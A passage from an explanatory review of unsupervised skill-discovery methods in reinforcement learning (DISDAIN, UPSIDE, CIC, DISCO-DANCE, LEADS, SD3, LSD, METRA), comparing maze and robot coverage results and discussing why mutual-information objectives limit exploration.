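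Coverage over all of training mostly shows that the bonus made the agent explore, which is what the bonus rewards. Coverage within a single episode is better evidence about the skills. By that measure, DISDAIN did clearly better in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, while all methods did about equally well in the other four games. Montezuma's Revenge is the most interesting of these because an agent has to cross several rooms to cover much of it.

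### A test by other researchers

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* independently tests DISDAIN in a comparison meant to support a competing method. Its researchers wrote their own version of DISDAIN's bonus and added it to DIAYN. They measured coverage by dividing each maze into 100 squares and counting those that the skills reached. The agent controlled a point in the two-dimensional mazes and the joints of a four-legged robot in the Ant mazes, though the discriminator received only the robot's position. The table gives average percentage coverage over ten runs.

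| Maze | DIAYN | DIAYN with DISDAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Y-shaped | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| W-shaped | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| S-shaped | 52.8 | 61.3 |
| Bottleneck | 52.4 | 61.7 |
| Ant, empty | 72.7 | 70.1 |
| Ant, U-shaped | 46.8 | 45.8 |
| Ant, Π-shaped | 22.5 | 22.9 |

The bonus increased coverage by 9 to 17 percentage points in the four point mazes with walls, more than variation between runs would explain. It made no real difference for the robot. Coverage here does not depend on the discriminator, so the gains in the point mazes support Strouse and colleagues' main claim better than their skill counts do.

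The same researchers also tested skills as a starting point for eight tasks with a simulated cheetah and a four-legged robot. After two million steps of training without a task, they picked the best skill for each task and trained it for another 100,000 steps. The average score was 529 with DISDAIN and 553 with DIAYN alone, compared with 422 for agents that started from scratch. DISDAIN scored higher than DIAYN alone in three of the four cheetah tasks and lower in all four robot tasks, where scores varied widely between runs.

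The researchers think two million steps were too few for the bonus to work, noting that the original grid-world experiment used billions. They tried ensembles of 2 to 40 members and weights from 10 to 100, and settled on only two members and a weight of 10 for these tasks. DISDAIN might therefore do better on robots with longer training or other settings. The researchers also object that the first skills to reach a new area can use up the bonus before the others benefit (see the next section).

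### Imitating unlabelled robot motions

*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (Li, Blaes and colleagues, 2022) used the bonus to teach a small four-legged robot, Solo 8, from recordings that mixed six ways of moving: crawl, walk, trot, leap, wave and stilt. Li and colleagues cut the recordings into clips of eight time steps and removed the labels, so the algorithm had to discover which clips belonged together.

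Their method, CASSI, uses two kinds of discriminator. An imitation discriminator learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded ones, and the policy earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its movements as recorded. This reward keeps the robot close to the recorded movements. An ensemble of skill discriminators provides the disagreement bonus and the usual skill reward, which trains the policy to produce a different movement for each label. Unlike Strouse and colleagues, Li and colleagues trained the members of the ensemble on different samples of the data, which should help keep their predictions different.

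With six labels, the policy learned all six movements and assigned each to its own label. Without the skill reward, every label produced the same movement. Li and colleagues confirmed this with a separate classifier trained on the true names of the movements, so the result does not depend on the skill discriminators' own scores. The skills also worked on the real robot without further training.

These results provide little evidence about the bonus itself, because Li and colleagues kept its weight at 1.0 in every experiment and never trained the full method without it. The recordings also remove much of the need for exploration, since they show the robot which movements are worth reaching. Li and colleagues also wanted the bonus to solve a slightly different problem. Early in training, all the labels produce similar movements, so the same movement appears under many labels and the skill reward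 is close to zero. The discriminators' uncertainty is then largely aleatoric, and the bonus would disappear once they converged on the same uncertain predictions.

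## 2021 to 2025: other ways to push skills into new states

DISDAIN adds a bonus to the skill reward without changing the rest of the algorithm. Between 2021 and 2025, other researchers made larger changes: they built long skills out of short ones, replaced the discriminator's reward with a reward for variety, made some skills imitate others, and changed which skills the agent practises. In mazes, these methods usually reached well beyond the area that DIAYN covered, but some produced erratic skills, and one depended on an estimate that failed on certain robots.

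### UPSIDE: long journeys from short skills

*Direct then Diffuse*, the paper that ran EDL with an oracle, introduced UPSIDE in 2021. The directed part of an UPSIDE policy takes the agent to some region in T steps. The diffusing part then takes H random steps, which scatter the agent over nearby states. The discriminator trains only on the states from the random steps, and the directed part receives the skill reward for them. If two skills stop close together, their random steps overlap and both lose reward, so training pushes them apart. DIAYN also uses random actions to keep skills apart, but it spreads them over the whole run, which makes it harder for a skill to reach a particular place.

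UPSIDE adjusts the number of skills, N, as it trains. It looks for the largest N at which every skill remains recognisable:

maximise N, subject to E[log q(z|s)] ≥ log η for every skill z

The threshold η is 0.8 in all the experiments. In practice, the algorithm averages the probabilities instead of their logarithms. It adds a skill if every skill passes, or removes the least recognisable one if any fails, and then trains again.

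Removing a skill can increase the mutual information. In the earlier example of four skills, two of which go to the same corner, the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If one of those two is removed, the remaining three skills go to three different corners and the mutual information rises to log 3, or 1.58 bits.

Once a group of skills passes the test, UPSIDE keeps them and trains a new group that starts where one of them ends. The skills form a tree. To run a skill in the third layer, the agent first runs the two that lead to it. UPSIDE keeps the states from finished skills in memory, so a new skill that returns to those states is hard to recognise and UPSIDE discards it.

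UPSIDE's tree reduces the problem of low rewards for new states but doesn't remove it. Each new group of skills only has to learn a short trip from the edge of the known area. UPSIDE also uses rewards between 0 and 1 instead of logarithms, so a confident wrong guess by the discriminator no longer lowers the reward by several nats.

The main experiment used two mazes, each 50 units by 50, and ten million steps of training. One was an enlarged version of the bottleneck maze in which the older methods had failed in tests by Campos and colleagues. The researchers divided each maze into 100 squares and counted how many the trained policies reached.

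| Method | Bottleneck maze | U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| DIAYN, 20 skills | 23.0 | 16.7 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30.0 | 25.3 |
| DIAYN in a tree, no diffusing part | 38.3 | 49.7 |
| EDL with an oracle, 50 skills | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| UPSIDE without the tree, 50 skills | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| UPSIDE | 85.7 | 71.3 |

With 20 skills, DIAYN covered less than random actions did. The diffusing part and the tree each improved on DIAYN, and combining them worked best.

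UPSIDE's lead does not come only from better exploration. EDL had samples from the whole maze, so it had nothing left to discover, yet its skills reached only a third of the bottleneck maze. Learning a long route was evidently hard in itself, and the researchers credit UPSIDE's tree with splitting that problem into easier ones.

On the four-legged Ant, DIAYN learned 20 recognisable skills, but each took the robot only a few steps before it stayed near the start. UPSIDE's skills took it further, and after further training they reached more of 48 hidden goals than DIAYN's did. With DIAYN's skills, two other robots, Half Cheetah and Walker, fell on their backs. With UPSIDE's, they also lay on their backs but moved forwards and backwards. The discriminator received only the robots' positions in these tests, so the designers had already decided that skills should differ in where the robots go.

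UPSIDE needs to return to the same starting state after each run, and it needs a state representation that makes places easy to tell apart. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* also objects that chained skills are difficult to adapt to a goal later. If the last skill in a chain comes closest to the goal, the agent can train that skill further, but the earlier ones stay fixed and the route may remain roundabout. Training the whole chain would move the points where the later skills begin.

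That paper tested its own version of UPSIDE, with a lower threshold of 0.5. In a Π-shaped Ant maze, this version never learned to reach the far end in 20 attempts. It did cover 79% of the squares in the paper's 10-by-10 bottleneck maze, compared with 52% for DIAYN. The paper therefore confirmed the gain in coverage but found the skills hard to reuse.

### CIC: a reward for varied transitions

Laskin, Liu and colleagues, in *Contrastive Intrinsic Control for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, first questioned how well DIAYN had explored. They compared it with an agent that received a fixed reward of 1 at every step. In the version of Hopper where episodes end when the robot falls, this agent got a higher task score than DIAYN. When every episode instead lasted 1,000 steps, both scored close to zero, while an agent rewarded for curiosity did better. Ending episodes at a fall therefore teaches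 balance by itself, much as Božić and colleagues suspected.

Laskin and colleagues blame the usual ways of estimating mutual information, not the objective. Their method, Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC), applies the forward form to transitions, where a transition τ is a state together with the next one:

I(τ;Z) = H(τ) − H(τ|Z)

Each skill is a list of 64 numbers instead of a label. One network turns each transition into a vector h, and another turns each skill into a vector. Contrastive learning trains the two networks together on batches of transitions and the skills that produced them. The networks learn to place each skill's vector close to that of its own transition and away from those of the other transitions in the batch.

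The reward estimates H(τ) from distances. For each new transition, the algorithm finds the k most similar ones among those in memory, with vectors h₁ to h_k, and pays a reward proportional to

(1/k) Σᵢ ln ‖h − hᵢ‖

This comes to −2.3 if all the neighbours are 0.1 away, and 0 if they are all 1 away. The reward therefore rises in unfamiliar states, where the discriminator's reward would usually fall.

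For their main results, Laskin and colleagues left the discriminating term out of the reward and used it only to train the vectors that determine the distance between two transitions. They compared several rewards on eight tasks with a simulated walker and a four-legged robot. The average score was 0.80 with the entropy reward alone, 0.62 when they added the discriminator's output, and 0.73 when they instead added its uncertainty, the idea behind DISDAIN. The researchers suspect that the combined rewards did worse because two terms need careful weighting, so the comparison does not show that a discriminating term is useless.

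The contrastive training still mattered, since the policy collapsed without it in a smaller test with three runs. The policy also collapsed when the discriminator's output was the only reward.

CIC's reward does not depend on the skill vector, so two skills receive the same reward for the same transition. This avoids the exploration penalty but also removes the direct incentive for skills to differ.

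The main experiment used the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), in which agents train for two million steps without a task and then for 100,000 steps on each of twelve tasks. CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier skill discovery method in the comparison, and 18% higher than the best other method of any kind. These figures measure how quickly the agents adapted to tasks, not how much of the environment they covered. Laskin and colleagues describe most of CIC's skills as chaotic and warn that such movements would probably break a real robot.

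APS (active pretraining with successor features), which Liu and Abbeel published in 2021, also combines an entropy reward based on nearest neighbours with a term that separates skills. Unlike CIC, it keeps the separating term in its reward, and it calculates that term from successor features, which predict the features of the states a policy will visit. Its skills are lists of at most 10 numbers. Laskin and colleagues think that short lists are too short to represent many behaviours. When they shortened CIC's lists to fewer than 10 numbers, CIC did no better than methods such as DIAYN.

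### DISCO-DANCE: skills that follow a guide

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* introduced DISCO-DANCE in 2023 and criticized novelty bonuses such as DISDAIN's. These bonuses shrink as the agent learns about a state, so the first skills to reach it can use them up. Suppose nine skills have settled in one room when a tenth reaches the next. The tenth collects the bonus there, and as the discriminators learn about the new room, little bonus is left for later skills. The first room has no bonus left either, so the other nine have no reward to guide them out.

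The paper criticizes the entropy bonuses in APS and State Marginal Matching (SMM) for pushing skills away from the places where they had settled without directing them towards any particular unexplored area. In a large or winding environment, most ways of leaving a crowded spot lead to places the skills have already visited.

DISCO-DANCE gives the skills a direction by having some of them imitate another:

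1. The agent runs every skill to its end and then takes random steps, a fifth as many as the skill itself took.
2. Among the states these random walks reach, the algorithm finds the one whose nearest neighbours are farthest away. The skill that led there becomes the guide.
3. Skills that the discriminator identifies with a probability of 0.5 or less become apprentices. If almost every skill is above that level, the algorithm adds new ones and makes them apprentices.
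4. Each apprentice receives the usual skill reward plus a guide reward.

The guide reward is

r_guide = −α (1 − q(z|s)) D_KL(apprentice's policy ‖ guide's policy)

The divergence D_KL measures how differently the two policies choose actions in the same state, and α is a weight. An apprentice that the discriminator identifies with probability 0.1 receives 0.9 of the full penalty for acting differently from the guide, and one identified with probability 0.4 receives 0.6. Above 0.5 the penalty stops, and the skill reward alone spreads the skills out in the area they have reached. The guide reward does not depend on novelty, so it does not shrink for later apprentices once the first has arrived.

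The random walks matter because the skill farthest from the others may lead to a dead end. In the bottleneck maze, DISCO-DANCE covered 86% of the squares, but only 70% when the researchers picked the most distant skill as the guide. Coverage was 77% when they made all the other skills apprentices, but results varied so much between the ten runs that the gap between 77% and 86% could be due to chance.

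#### Do the experiments bear out the objection?

The researchers compared coverage in mazes of increasing difficulty. The next table gives each method's gain in coverage over DIAYN in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The first four columns are mazes for a moving point, and the last two are for Ant.

| Method | Y | W | S | Bottleneck | Ant, U | Ant, Π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISDAIN | 17.4 | 13.5 | 8.5 | 9.3 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
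| SMM | 19.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| APS | 20.2 | 10.0 | 27.4 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| DISCO-DANCE | 29.3 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 33.9 | 21.5 | 16.5 |

The bonuses generally helped less in harder mazes, which is consistent with the objection, although APS had its largest gain in the S-shaped maze. DISCO-DANCE kept most of its advantage. But a maze can be hard for several reasons, and the table does not show which skills received a bonus or when the bonus ran out.

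In a more direct test of the claim, the researchers added new skills to DIAYN and DISDAIN partway through training, as DISCO-DANCE does. The new skills stayed near the starting state and overlapped with the old ones, so coverage did not grow and the discriminator became less accurate. The result shows that skills added late still face the exploration penalty. It is consistent with earlier skills having used up DISDAIN's bonus, but it does not show that this was the cause, because DIAYN has no bonus and its new skills behaved the same way.

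In Four Rooms, however, DISDAIN's skills spread over the whole grid, so the first skills to arrive did not shut out the rest. That experiment ran for far longer, so the objection may hold when training is short. Recording the bonus each skill received would test this directly, but nobody did so in these comparisons.

#### Later tasks and costs

DISCO-DANCE's skills were also useful starting points. In the Π-shaped Ant maze, DISCO-DANCE was the only method to reach the far goal in all 20 runs. On the eight tasks with the simulated cheetah and four-legged robot, its average score was 655, compared with 553 for DIAYN, although scores on the four-legged robot varied widely.

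The guide reward also helped a different kind of skill reward. LSD, a distance-based method discussed in the next section, covered 38.8% of the Π-shaped maze by itself and 45.8% with guidance. DISCO-DANCE, which adds guidance to a discriminator reward, covered 39.0%, so changing the skill reward helped about as much in this maze as adding guidance.

Finding a guide takes extra steps. With 30 skills of 50 steps each and 10 random steps after each skill, one round takes 1,800 steps. For robots with episodes of 1,000 steps, the researchers reduced this overhead by adding the random walks to ordinary training runs. The method also assumes that a skill ends in roughly the same place each time, which may not hold in a highly random environment. With camera images, judging which states are isolated takes a lot of computation.

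### LEADS: estimating where each skill goes

*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which mutual information does not distinguish good exploration from bad. In the first set of four skills, each skill stays in its own cell, so H(S) is ln 4 and H(S|Z) is 0. In the second set of four, each skill divides its time evenly between two cells of its own, so H(S) is ln 8 and H(S|Z) is ln 2. The mutual information is ln 4 for both sets, although the second covers twice as many cells.

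Their method, LEADS, replaces the discriminator with an estimate of the successor state measure. This measure describes how often a skill will visit a state s₂ after starting from s₁, with less weight on visits that come later:

p(s₂|s₁,z) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s₂ | s₀ = s₁, z)

With γ = 0.95, as in the experiments, a visit that is certain to happen after 10 steps adds 0.60 to the successor state measure, and one after 20 steps adds 0.36. A discriminator only learns to predict the skill from a state, while the successor state measure also contains information about how the agent gets from one state to another.

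LEADS still trains a classifier to make the estimate. Given a skill z and two states, s₁ and s₂, the classifier predicts whether s₂ came from the states that z visits after s₁ or from the pooled states of all skills. Its output yields the ratio m(s₁,s₂,z) = p(s₂|s₁,z)/p(s₂), which is above 1 when s₂ is more likely under z after s₁ than it is in the pooled states.

In each round of training, every skill gets a target state s₂ from among those it has recently visited. The algorithm picks a state that this skill is likely to reach but that earlier policies rarely visited and the other skills seldom reach now. The policy then learns to increase

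ln [ m(s₁,s₂,z) / (1 + Σ_z′ m(s₁,s₂,z′)) ]

Suppose skill 3 has m = 4 for its target, one other skill has m = 1 and the rest have m = 0. The expression is ln(4/6), or −0.41. If training raises skill 3's value to 9 and lowers the other skill's to 0, the expression rises to ln(9/10), or −0.11, because skill 3 now goes to the target more often and no other skill goes there.

Choosing targets this way favors rarely visited states, which the usual skill reward does not do. Le Tolguenec and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting objective is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information. They describe LEADS as working without exploration bonuses, but its choice of targets has much the same effect.

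The LEADS experiments used six skills and five runs per environment, in mazes where hitting a wall ends the episode and on simulated robot arms and fingers. The table gives coverage as a percentage of the highest coverage any run achieved. RND is the pure exploration method that served as a baseline for DISDAIN, and the fourth column gives the best result among three distance-based methods.

| Environment | RND | DIAYN | Best distance-based | LEADS |
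|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 39.6 | 55.0 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Hard maze | 30.8 | 43.8 | 70.0 | 90.8 |
| Fetch-Reach (arm) | 17.6 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 88.6 |
| Fetch-Slide (arm and puck) | 21.6 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 91.3 |
| Finger | 21.3 | 53.8 | 93.0 | 81.6 |

The lead is clear in the two mazes and in Fetch-Slide. In Fetch-Reach, five runs are too few to rule out chance. Surprisingly, RND covered less than DIAYN in every environment even though it is an exploration method, which raises some doubt about how well the baselines suited these tests.

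LEADS works only where the estimate is good. On Half Cheetah, the estimated measure did not match the positions the skills visited, even after the researchers tried many settings, and LEADS performed poorly. It had similar trouble on several other standard robots. LEADS avoids relying on a discriminator's guesses in new states, but it relies instead on a more demanding estimate, which has to describe where every skill goes from every starting state.

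### Two methods from 2025

#### Practising the skills that are improving

*Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes how often the agent practises each skill. Most methods sample all skills equally often, although the agent may have finished learning some and barely started others. The paper's method, regret-aware skill discovery, builds on METRA, a distance-based method, so it doesn't use a discriminator reward.

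It scores each skill by how much the agent's expected return for that skill has risen since the previous stage of training:

Reg_k(z) = V_k(s₀|z) − V_{k−1}(s₀|z)

Here V_k(s₀|z) is the return the agent expects from skill z at stage k, starting from s₀. Regret normally means the distance from the best possible result, but nobody knows the best result for a skill, so Zhang and colleagues use recent improvement instead. A skill whose expected return rises from 2 to 5 scores 3, while one that stays at 8 scores 0 because the agent has probably mastered it. A skill that is still too difficult also scores about 0, so the agent leaves it aside until progress on easier skills makes it learnable.

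A second network, the skill generator, learns to propose skills with high scores. When Eysenbach and colleagues let DIAYN learn how often to draw each skill, it soon practised only the few that were already distinct. Regret-aware sampling tends to do the opposite, practising skills less once they have been learned. The method also keeps up to 15 earlier generators in use so that the agent does not forget the skills it learned from them.

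In a large Ant maze, the agent reached 51% of test goals without further training, compared with 45% for the better of two versions of METRA and 4% for DIAYN. Averaged over three runs, it completed 5.1 of seven tasks in a simulated kitchen observed through images, and METRA completed 3.9. With longer skill vectors, the averages were 4.6 and 4.0, but METRA's results varied too much for that gap to mean much.

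On an open plain, Ant covered less ground with the new method than with METRA or LSD. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because every direction there is equally promising, so sampling skills uniformly is already the best strategy. The score also tends to be too high for skills the agent has never tried, so the generator has to stay close to states the agent has seen.

#### Giving each skill its own exploration bonus

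*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* presents SD3, which keeps a reward for separating skills and adds exploration within each one. A network estimates d_z(s), how often skill z visits state s. With N equally likely skills, the separating reward is

r(s,z) = ln [ λ d_z(s) / ( (λ d_z(s) + Σ_{z′≠z} d_z′(s)) / N ) ]

When λ is 1, this is the forward-form reward that Campos and colleagues analysed. A larger λ reduces the penalty for overlap between skills. In a state that ten skills visit equally often, the reward is 0 with λ = 1 and 0.60 nats with λ = 2. The maximum reward is still ln N, which skills can reach without exploring.

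The researchers therefore add a bonus from the same network. In a simplified setting with a finite number of states, they show that it behaves approximately like

(|S|/2) / (n(s,z) + κ)

where |S| is the number of states, κ is a small constant and n(s,z) counts how often skill z has visited s. The count belongs to one skill. If skill 3 has visited a room a thousand times and skill 4 never has, the room still carries the full bonus for skill 4. DISDAIN pays every skill the same bonus in the same state, so SD3 offers an answer to the objection about used-up bonuses, though its researchers did not test it on that point.

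SD3 scored slightly higher than CIC on URLB, 77.4% to 75.2%. With noise added during pre-training, SD3 kept 86% of its normal score on average, while CIC kept 72%. Noise can raise an entropy reward without making behavior more varied. SD3's network works only with a fixed set of separate skills, not with continuous skill vectors like CIC's.

### Coverage and recognisable skills

Skills can cover many states and still be impossible to tell apart. If the four two-cell skills in the example from Le Tolguenec and colleagues each wandered over all eight cells instead, coverage would not change, but the mutual information would fall to 0.

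In a maze experiment in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, each method learned ten skills in 250,000 steps. DIAYN and DADS produced separate paths that never reached the right-hand side. CIC covered the most ground, but its skills' paths overlapped. SD3 reached the point farthest from the start, and its paths were still easy to distinguish. These comparisons are based on plots, with no numerical score for coverage or distinguishability.

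The SD3 experiments also varied the weight of the exploration bonus in a maze. At 0 and 0.02, the skills were distinct but left part of the maze unexplored. At 0.08, the agent explored thoroughly, but runs of the same skill ended in scattered places. A weight of 0.04 gave a reasonable balance in that maze. With no bonus, the agent explored too little even though SD3 used estimated densities in place of a discriminator.

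The other designs balance recognisability and coverage differently. UPSIDE accepts only skills that pass a recognisability threshold, so only those skills can extend its coverage. A lower threshold would admit more skills but also more overlap between them. DISCO-DANCE lets apprentice skills resemble their guide skill for a while, then relies on the skill reward to separate them. LEADS builds both aims into its choice of target, which leaves the designer fewer weights to set but makes the whole method depend on one estimate. Regret-aware skill discovery leaves the balance to its underlying distance-based reward and changes only which skills the agent practises.

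CIC gives up the most recognisability, and later work has restored some of it. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) builds on CIC but rewards the agent for the discriminating term as well as for entropy. Neither term makes skills useful to people, so a person labels short clips of behaviour as running, jumping or another relevant kind, or as irrelevant. The method then assigns each skill to one of the relevant kinds and adds a third reward for movements that fit it.

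## 2022 to 2025: is the discriminator at fault, or mutual information itself?

Researchers have two explanations for skills that stay near the start. The first, called pessimistic exploration, is that the discriminator gives too little reward for states it has not seen. The second is that skills that differ only slightly already receive the maximum reward, so going further adds nothing. A better discriminator would remove the penalty on new states but not this reward ceiling. LSD (2022) and METRA (2023) therefore replaced mutual information with a reward for distance travelled, and their simulated robots went much further than DIAYN's. A 2024 reply explained most of METRA's success in terms of mutual information, but the reply's own method failed when the policy's reward included the whole mutual information bound.

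### How little the skills need to differ

Once skills are fully distinguishable, moving them further apart adds no mutual information. Four such skills give 2 bits whether they occupy neighbouring cells or the corners of a room. Distance does help while the skills overlap. Suppose two skills' end points are normally distributed around their targets with a standard deviation of 1 unit. With targets at −1 and +1, the mutual information is about 0.49 bits. It rises to 0.91 bits with targets at −2 and +2 and to 0.99 bits at −3 and +3, after which there is almost nothing left to gain. Maximizing mutual information therefore encourages a skill to travel a few times its own scatter, but no further.

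The main objection to mutual information in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is that its value stays the same when the states are rescaled, or transformed in any other reversible way, so infinitely many sets of skills are equally good. Training tends to find the set that is easiest to learn. For a four-legged robot, holding its legs at different angles is much easier than walking in different directions. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that minor differences are enough if the discriminator can detect them.

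### The maze and Four Rooms compared

Two experiments described earlier help to separate the explanations, because the ceiling has different consequences in each.

Campos and colleagues trained ten skills in a 10-by-10 maze. With ten skills, the mutual information can be at most log 10, about 3.3 bits. Ten end points spaced one unit apart fit into a patch of three units by two, so ten precise skills can reach that maximum within the patch, and spreading over the whole maze would not increase the mutual information further.

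Campos and colleagues blame the approximations and stress that EDL covered this maze with the same objective. But an oracle had supplied EDL's states, so the result shows only that the objective permits full coverage, not that it requires it.

Four Rooms, the grid world in which Strouse and colleagues tested DISDAIN, is different because the agent has 128 labels but can end a run in only 103 cells. To maximize mutual information, it has to use every cell, and 25 of them have to take two labels each. If the labels are equally likely and every run of a given skill ends in the same cell, the average reward is 6.61 bits, or about 98 effective skills. The best runs with an exploration bonus came close, at about 90.

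Agents without a bonus never exceeded 30 effective skills, or 4.91 bits. This was 1.7 bits below the best possible score, and they could have scored higher by spreading into the other rooms. The objective required coverage here, so this was a failure to optimise.

The rewards could keep an agent stuck in one room. If the four rooms are about equal in size, each has about 26 cells, so 128 labels confined to one room have to share cells, with about five labels in each. A discriminator that has learned this gives each of a cell's labels a probability of 1/5, and the reward is log(128/5), or 4.7 bits. A skill that moves to an empty cell in the next room could eventually earn log 128, or 7 bits, a gain of 2.3 bits. On its first visit, though, it earns 0 if the discriminator assigns every label equal probability there, so the agent has to give up 4.7 bits first.

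This fits pessimistic exploration well, but another possible cause is that an agent with only 20 steps may rarely get far into the next room by chance, whatever the reward there. Strouse and colleagues distinguish this difficulty, which also affects agents with fixed rewards, from the penalty that the discriminator adds. Their experiment does not separate the two, because a simple count bonus worked as well as DISDAIN, and rewarding visits to new cells would help with both problems.

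The average skill reward is a useful first check when coverage is poor. If it is well below the ceiling, the agent has failed to optimise its objective, and better exploration or a better discriminator might help. If it is close to the ceiling, neither change can raise it much further. This was the case in the Half Cheetah runs of Božić and colleagues, where the discriminator easily recognised 50 motionless poses.

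### Training that reduces movement

Park and colleagues also measured how far a robot's state changes between the start and end of a run. On Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, trained DIAYN and DADS agents changed their state less than a policy that acted at random.

The ceiling explains why training doesn't push skills to move further, but not why it would make them move less. Park and colleagues attribute the reduced movement to predictability. A robot that runs or jumps ends up in a slightly different state each time, while a held pose is easy to recognise, so holding still gives a higher skill reward. Pessimistic exploration could add to the effect, since the discriminator has been trained least on the states that a random policy reaches least often.

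The loss of movement made the skills less useful. In one test, a controller chose among eight learned skills to get Half Cheetah over hurdles. It did worse with DIAYN and DADS skills trained for two million episodes than with those trained for 500,000. More training should have reduced the discriminator's uncertainty, so this result favours an explanation based on the objective.

Researchers had often dealt with the problem by showing the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, as in the UPSIDE tests. The robot then has to move, but it no longer learns skills that differ in other ways.

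### LSD: a reward that grows with distance

Park and colleagues' own method, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), starts from the reward that VIC would use if each skill were a vector instead of a label. In two dimensions, the skill z = (1, 0) might come to mean "go east". A network φ turns each state into a vector of the same length, and the discriminator guesses that the skill was the change in φ over the run, Δφ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the discriminator's uncertainty is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the reward is, apart from a constant,

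−½‖z − Δφ‖² = Δφ · z − ½‖Δφ‖² − ½‖z‖²

The last term does not depend on the agent's actions. The first is large when Δφ is long and points in the direction of z, and the second reduces the reward as Δφ gets longer. Their sum is highest when Δφ equals z. The agent then gains nothing from a larger change, and φ can assign the right vectors to tiny differences in the robot's joint angles.

LSD keeps only the first term. By itself this would be too easy to maximise, because φ could simply multiply its outputs by a million. LSD therefore adds a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function can change:

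maximise E[Δφ · z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

Now Δφ cannot be longer than the change in the state, so the agent can increase its reward only by changing its state more. If φ simply outputs the agent's position, the skill (1, 0) earns 3 for ending three units to the east and 30 for ending thirty units to the east. The total is the sum of a reward for each step, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where s′ is the state after s.

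When skills have separate labels, LSD also uses codes that average to zero, so that skills that all behave the same way earn no reward on average. Suppose there are two labels, the robot goes to the same distant place under both, and φ gives this place the value (10, 0). With the usual codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rewards are 10 and 0, an average of 5 even though the skills do not differ. With LSD's codes, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the rewards are 10 and −10, an average of 0.

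#### Results and limits

With two-dimensional skills, the Ant trained with LSD walked far from the start in almost every direction, while the one trained with DIAYN only took up poses. Park and colleagues counted the one-by-one squares of ground that 200 random runs entered, and averaged the counts over eight training runs. LSD covered more squares than every other method on both Ant and Humanoid, including versions of DIAYN and DADS that identified skills from position alone. It also beat the exploration stage of EDL.

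The skills can differ in more than position. With 16 labels, Ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

The learned directions also worked in places the agent had not seen. In a simple test, the agent was a point that could move up to one unit per step along each axis. During training, it started within 10 units of the centre and had ten steps. It was then given goals up to 80 units away along each axis, and at every step it used the skill that pointed from φ of the current state towards φ of the goal. LSD reached 92% of these goals, and DIAYN reached 5%.

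Park and colleagues removed parts of LSD one at a time on Ant, and coverage dropped sharply each time. Adding the Lipschitz constraint to DIAYN's reward did not make the robot travel either, because that reward still reaches its maximum at a particular value of φ. The robot did travel when they combined a constrained φ with a reward that has no such maximum.

LSD depends on a meaningful distance between states. Park and colleagues rescaled each part of the robot's state before training and noted that the shape of the rescaled reachable region affects which skills the agent learns. With camera images, the distance between two states is the difference between their pixels, which may have little to do with how far the robot has moved.

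### METRA: distance in steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaced this distance with temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. It does not depend on how the state is described. Two spots on opposite sides of a wall are far apart by this measure if the way round is long, even though they are close in a straight line.

Their theoretical argument begins by writing mutual information as a comparison between two distributions:

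I(S;Z) = D_KL(p(s,z) ‖ p(s)p(z))

Here p(s,z) describes how skills and states actually occur together, and p(s)p(z) describes how they would occur if the skill had no effect on the state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, ignores distance. METRA's starting point is the Wasserstein dependency measure, which compares the same two distributions by the cost of turning one into the other:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

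The score is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose two equally likely skills stop at −x and +x. If the skill had no effect, both would stop at −x half the time and at +x half the time. Changing the actual distribution into this one means moving half the probability a distance of 2x, which gives a score of x if probability moves only between states. Skills that stop 100 units from the start therefore score a hundred times as much as skills that stop 1 unit away, although the mutual information is 1 bit in both cases.

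This measure is hard to compute, so Park and colleagues simplify it. They use a known result that turns it into a search for the best scoring function, restrict that function to the product φ(s) · z, and consider only the final state of each run. The result is METRA's objective:

maximise E[Σₜ (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all adjacent states s and s′

If φ changes by at most 1 in a single step, it changes by at most k in k steps, so constraining adjacent states is enough to limit how much φ can differ between any two states. The reward for each step is (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, as in LSD, whose objective is the same simplified measure with straight-line distance instead of the number of steps.

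METRA's reward adds up to the total change in φ along z. With a skill vector of length 1, a robot that runs for 200 steps can earn up to 200. One that reaches a pose in five steps and holds it can earn at most 5, and one that rocks back and forth between two poses gains and loses the same amount. The total is limited only by how far the agent can get in the time available, not by log N.

METRA also changes the rewards behind pessimistic exploration. With a discriminator, a robot can collect log N at every step by standing in a familiar spot, and it loses that reward if it leaves. With METRA, standing still earns 0, so the agent no longer gives up a steady reward when it explores. The reward for entering a new state depends on what φ predicts there and could still be too low. Like EDL, METRA removes both suspected causes at once, so its success does not show which one limited DIAYN.

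#### Training and coverage

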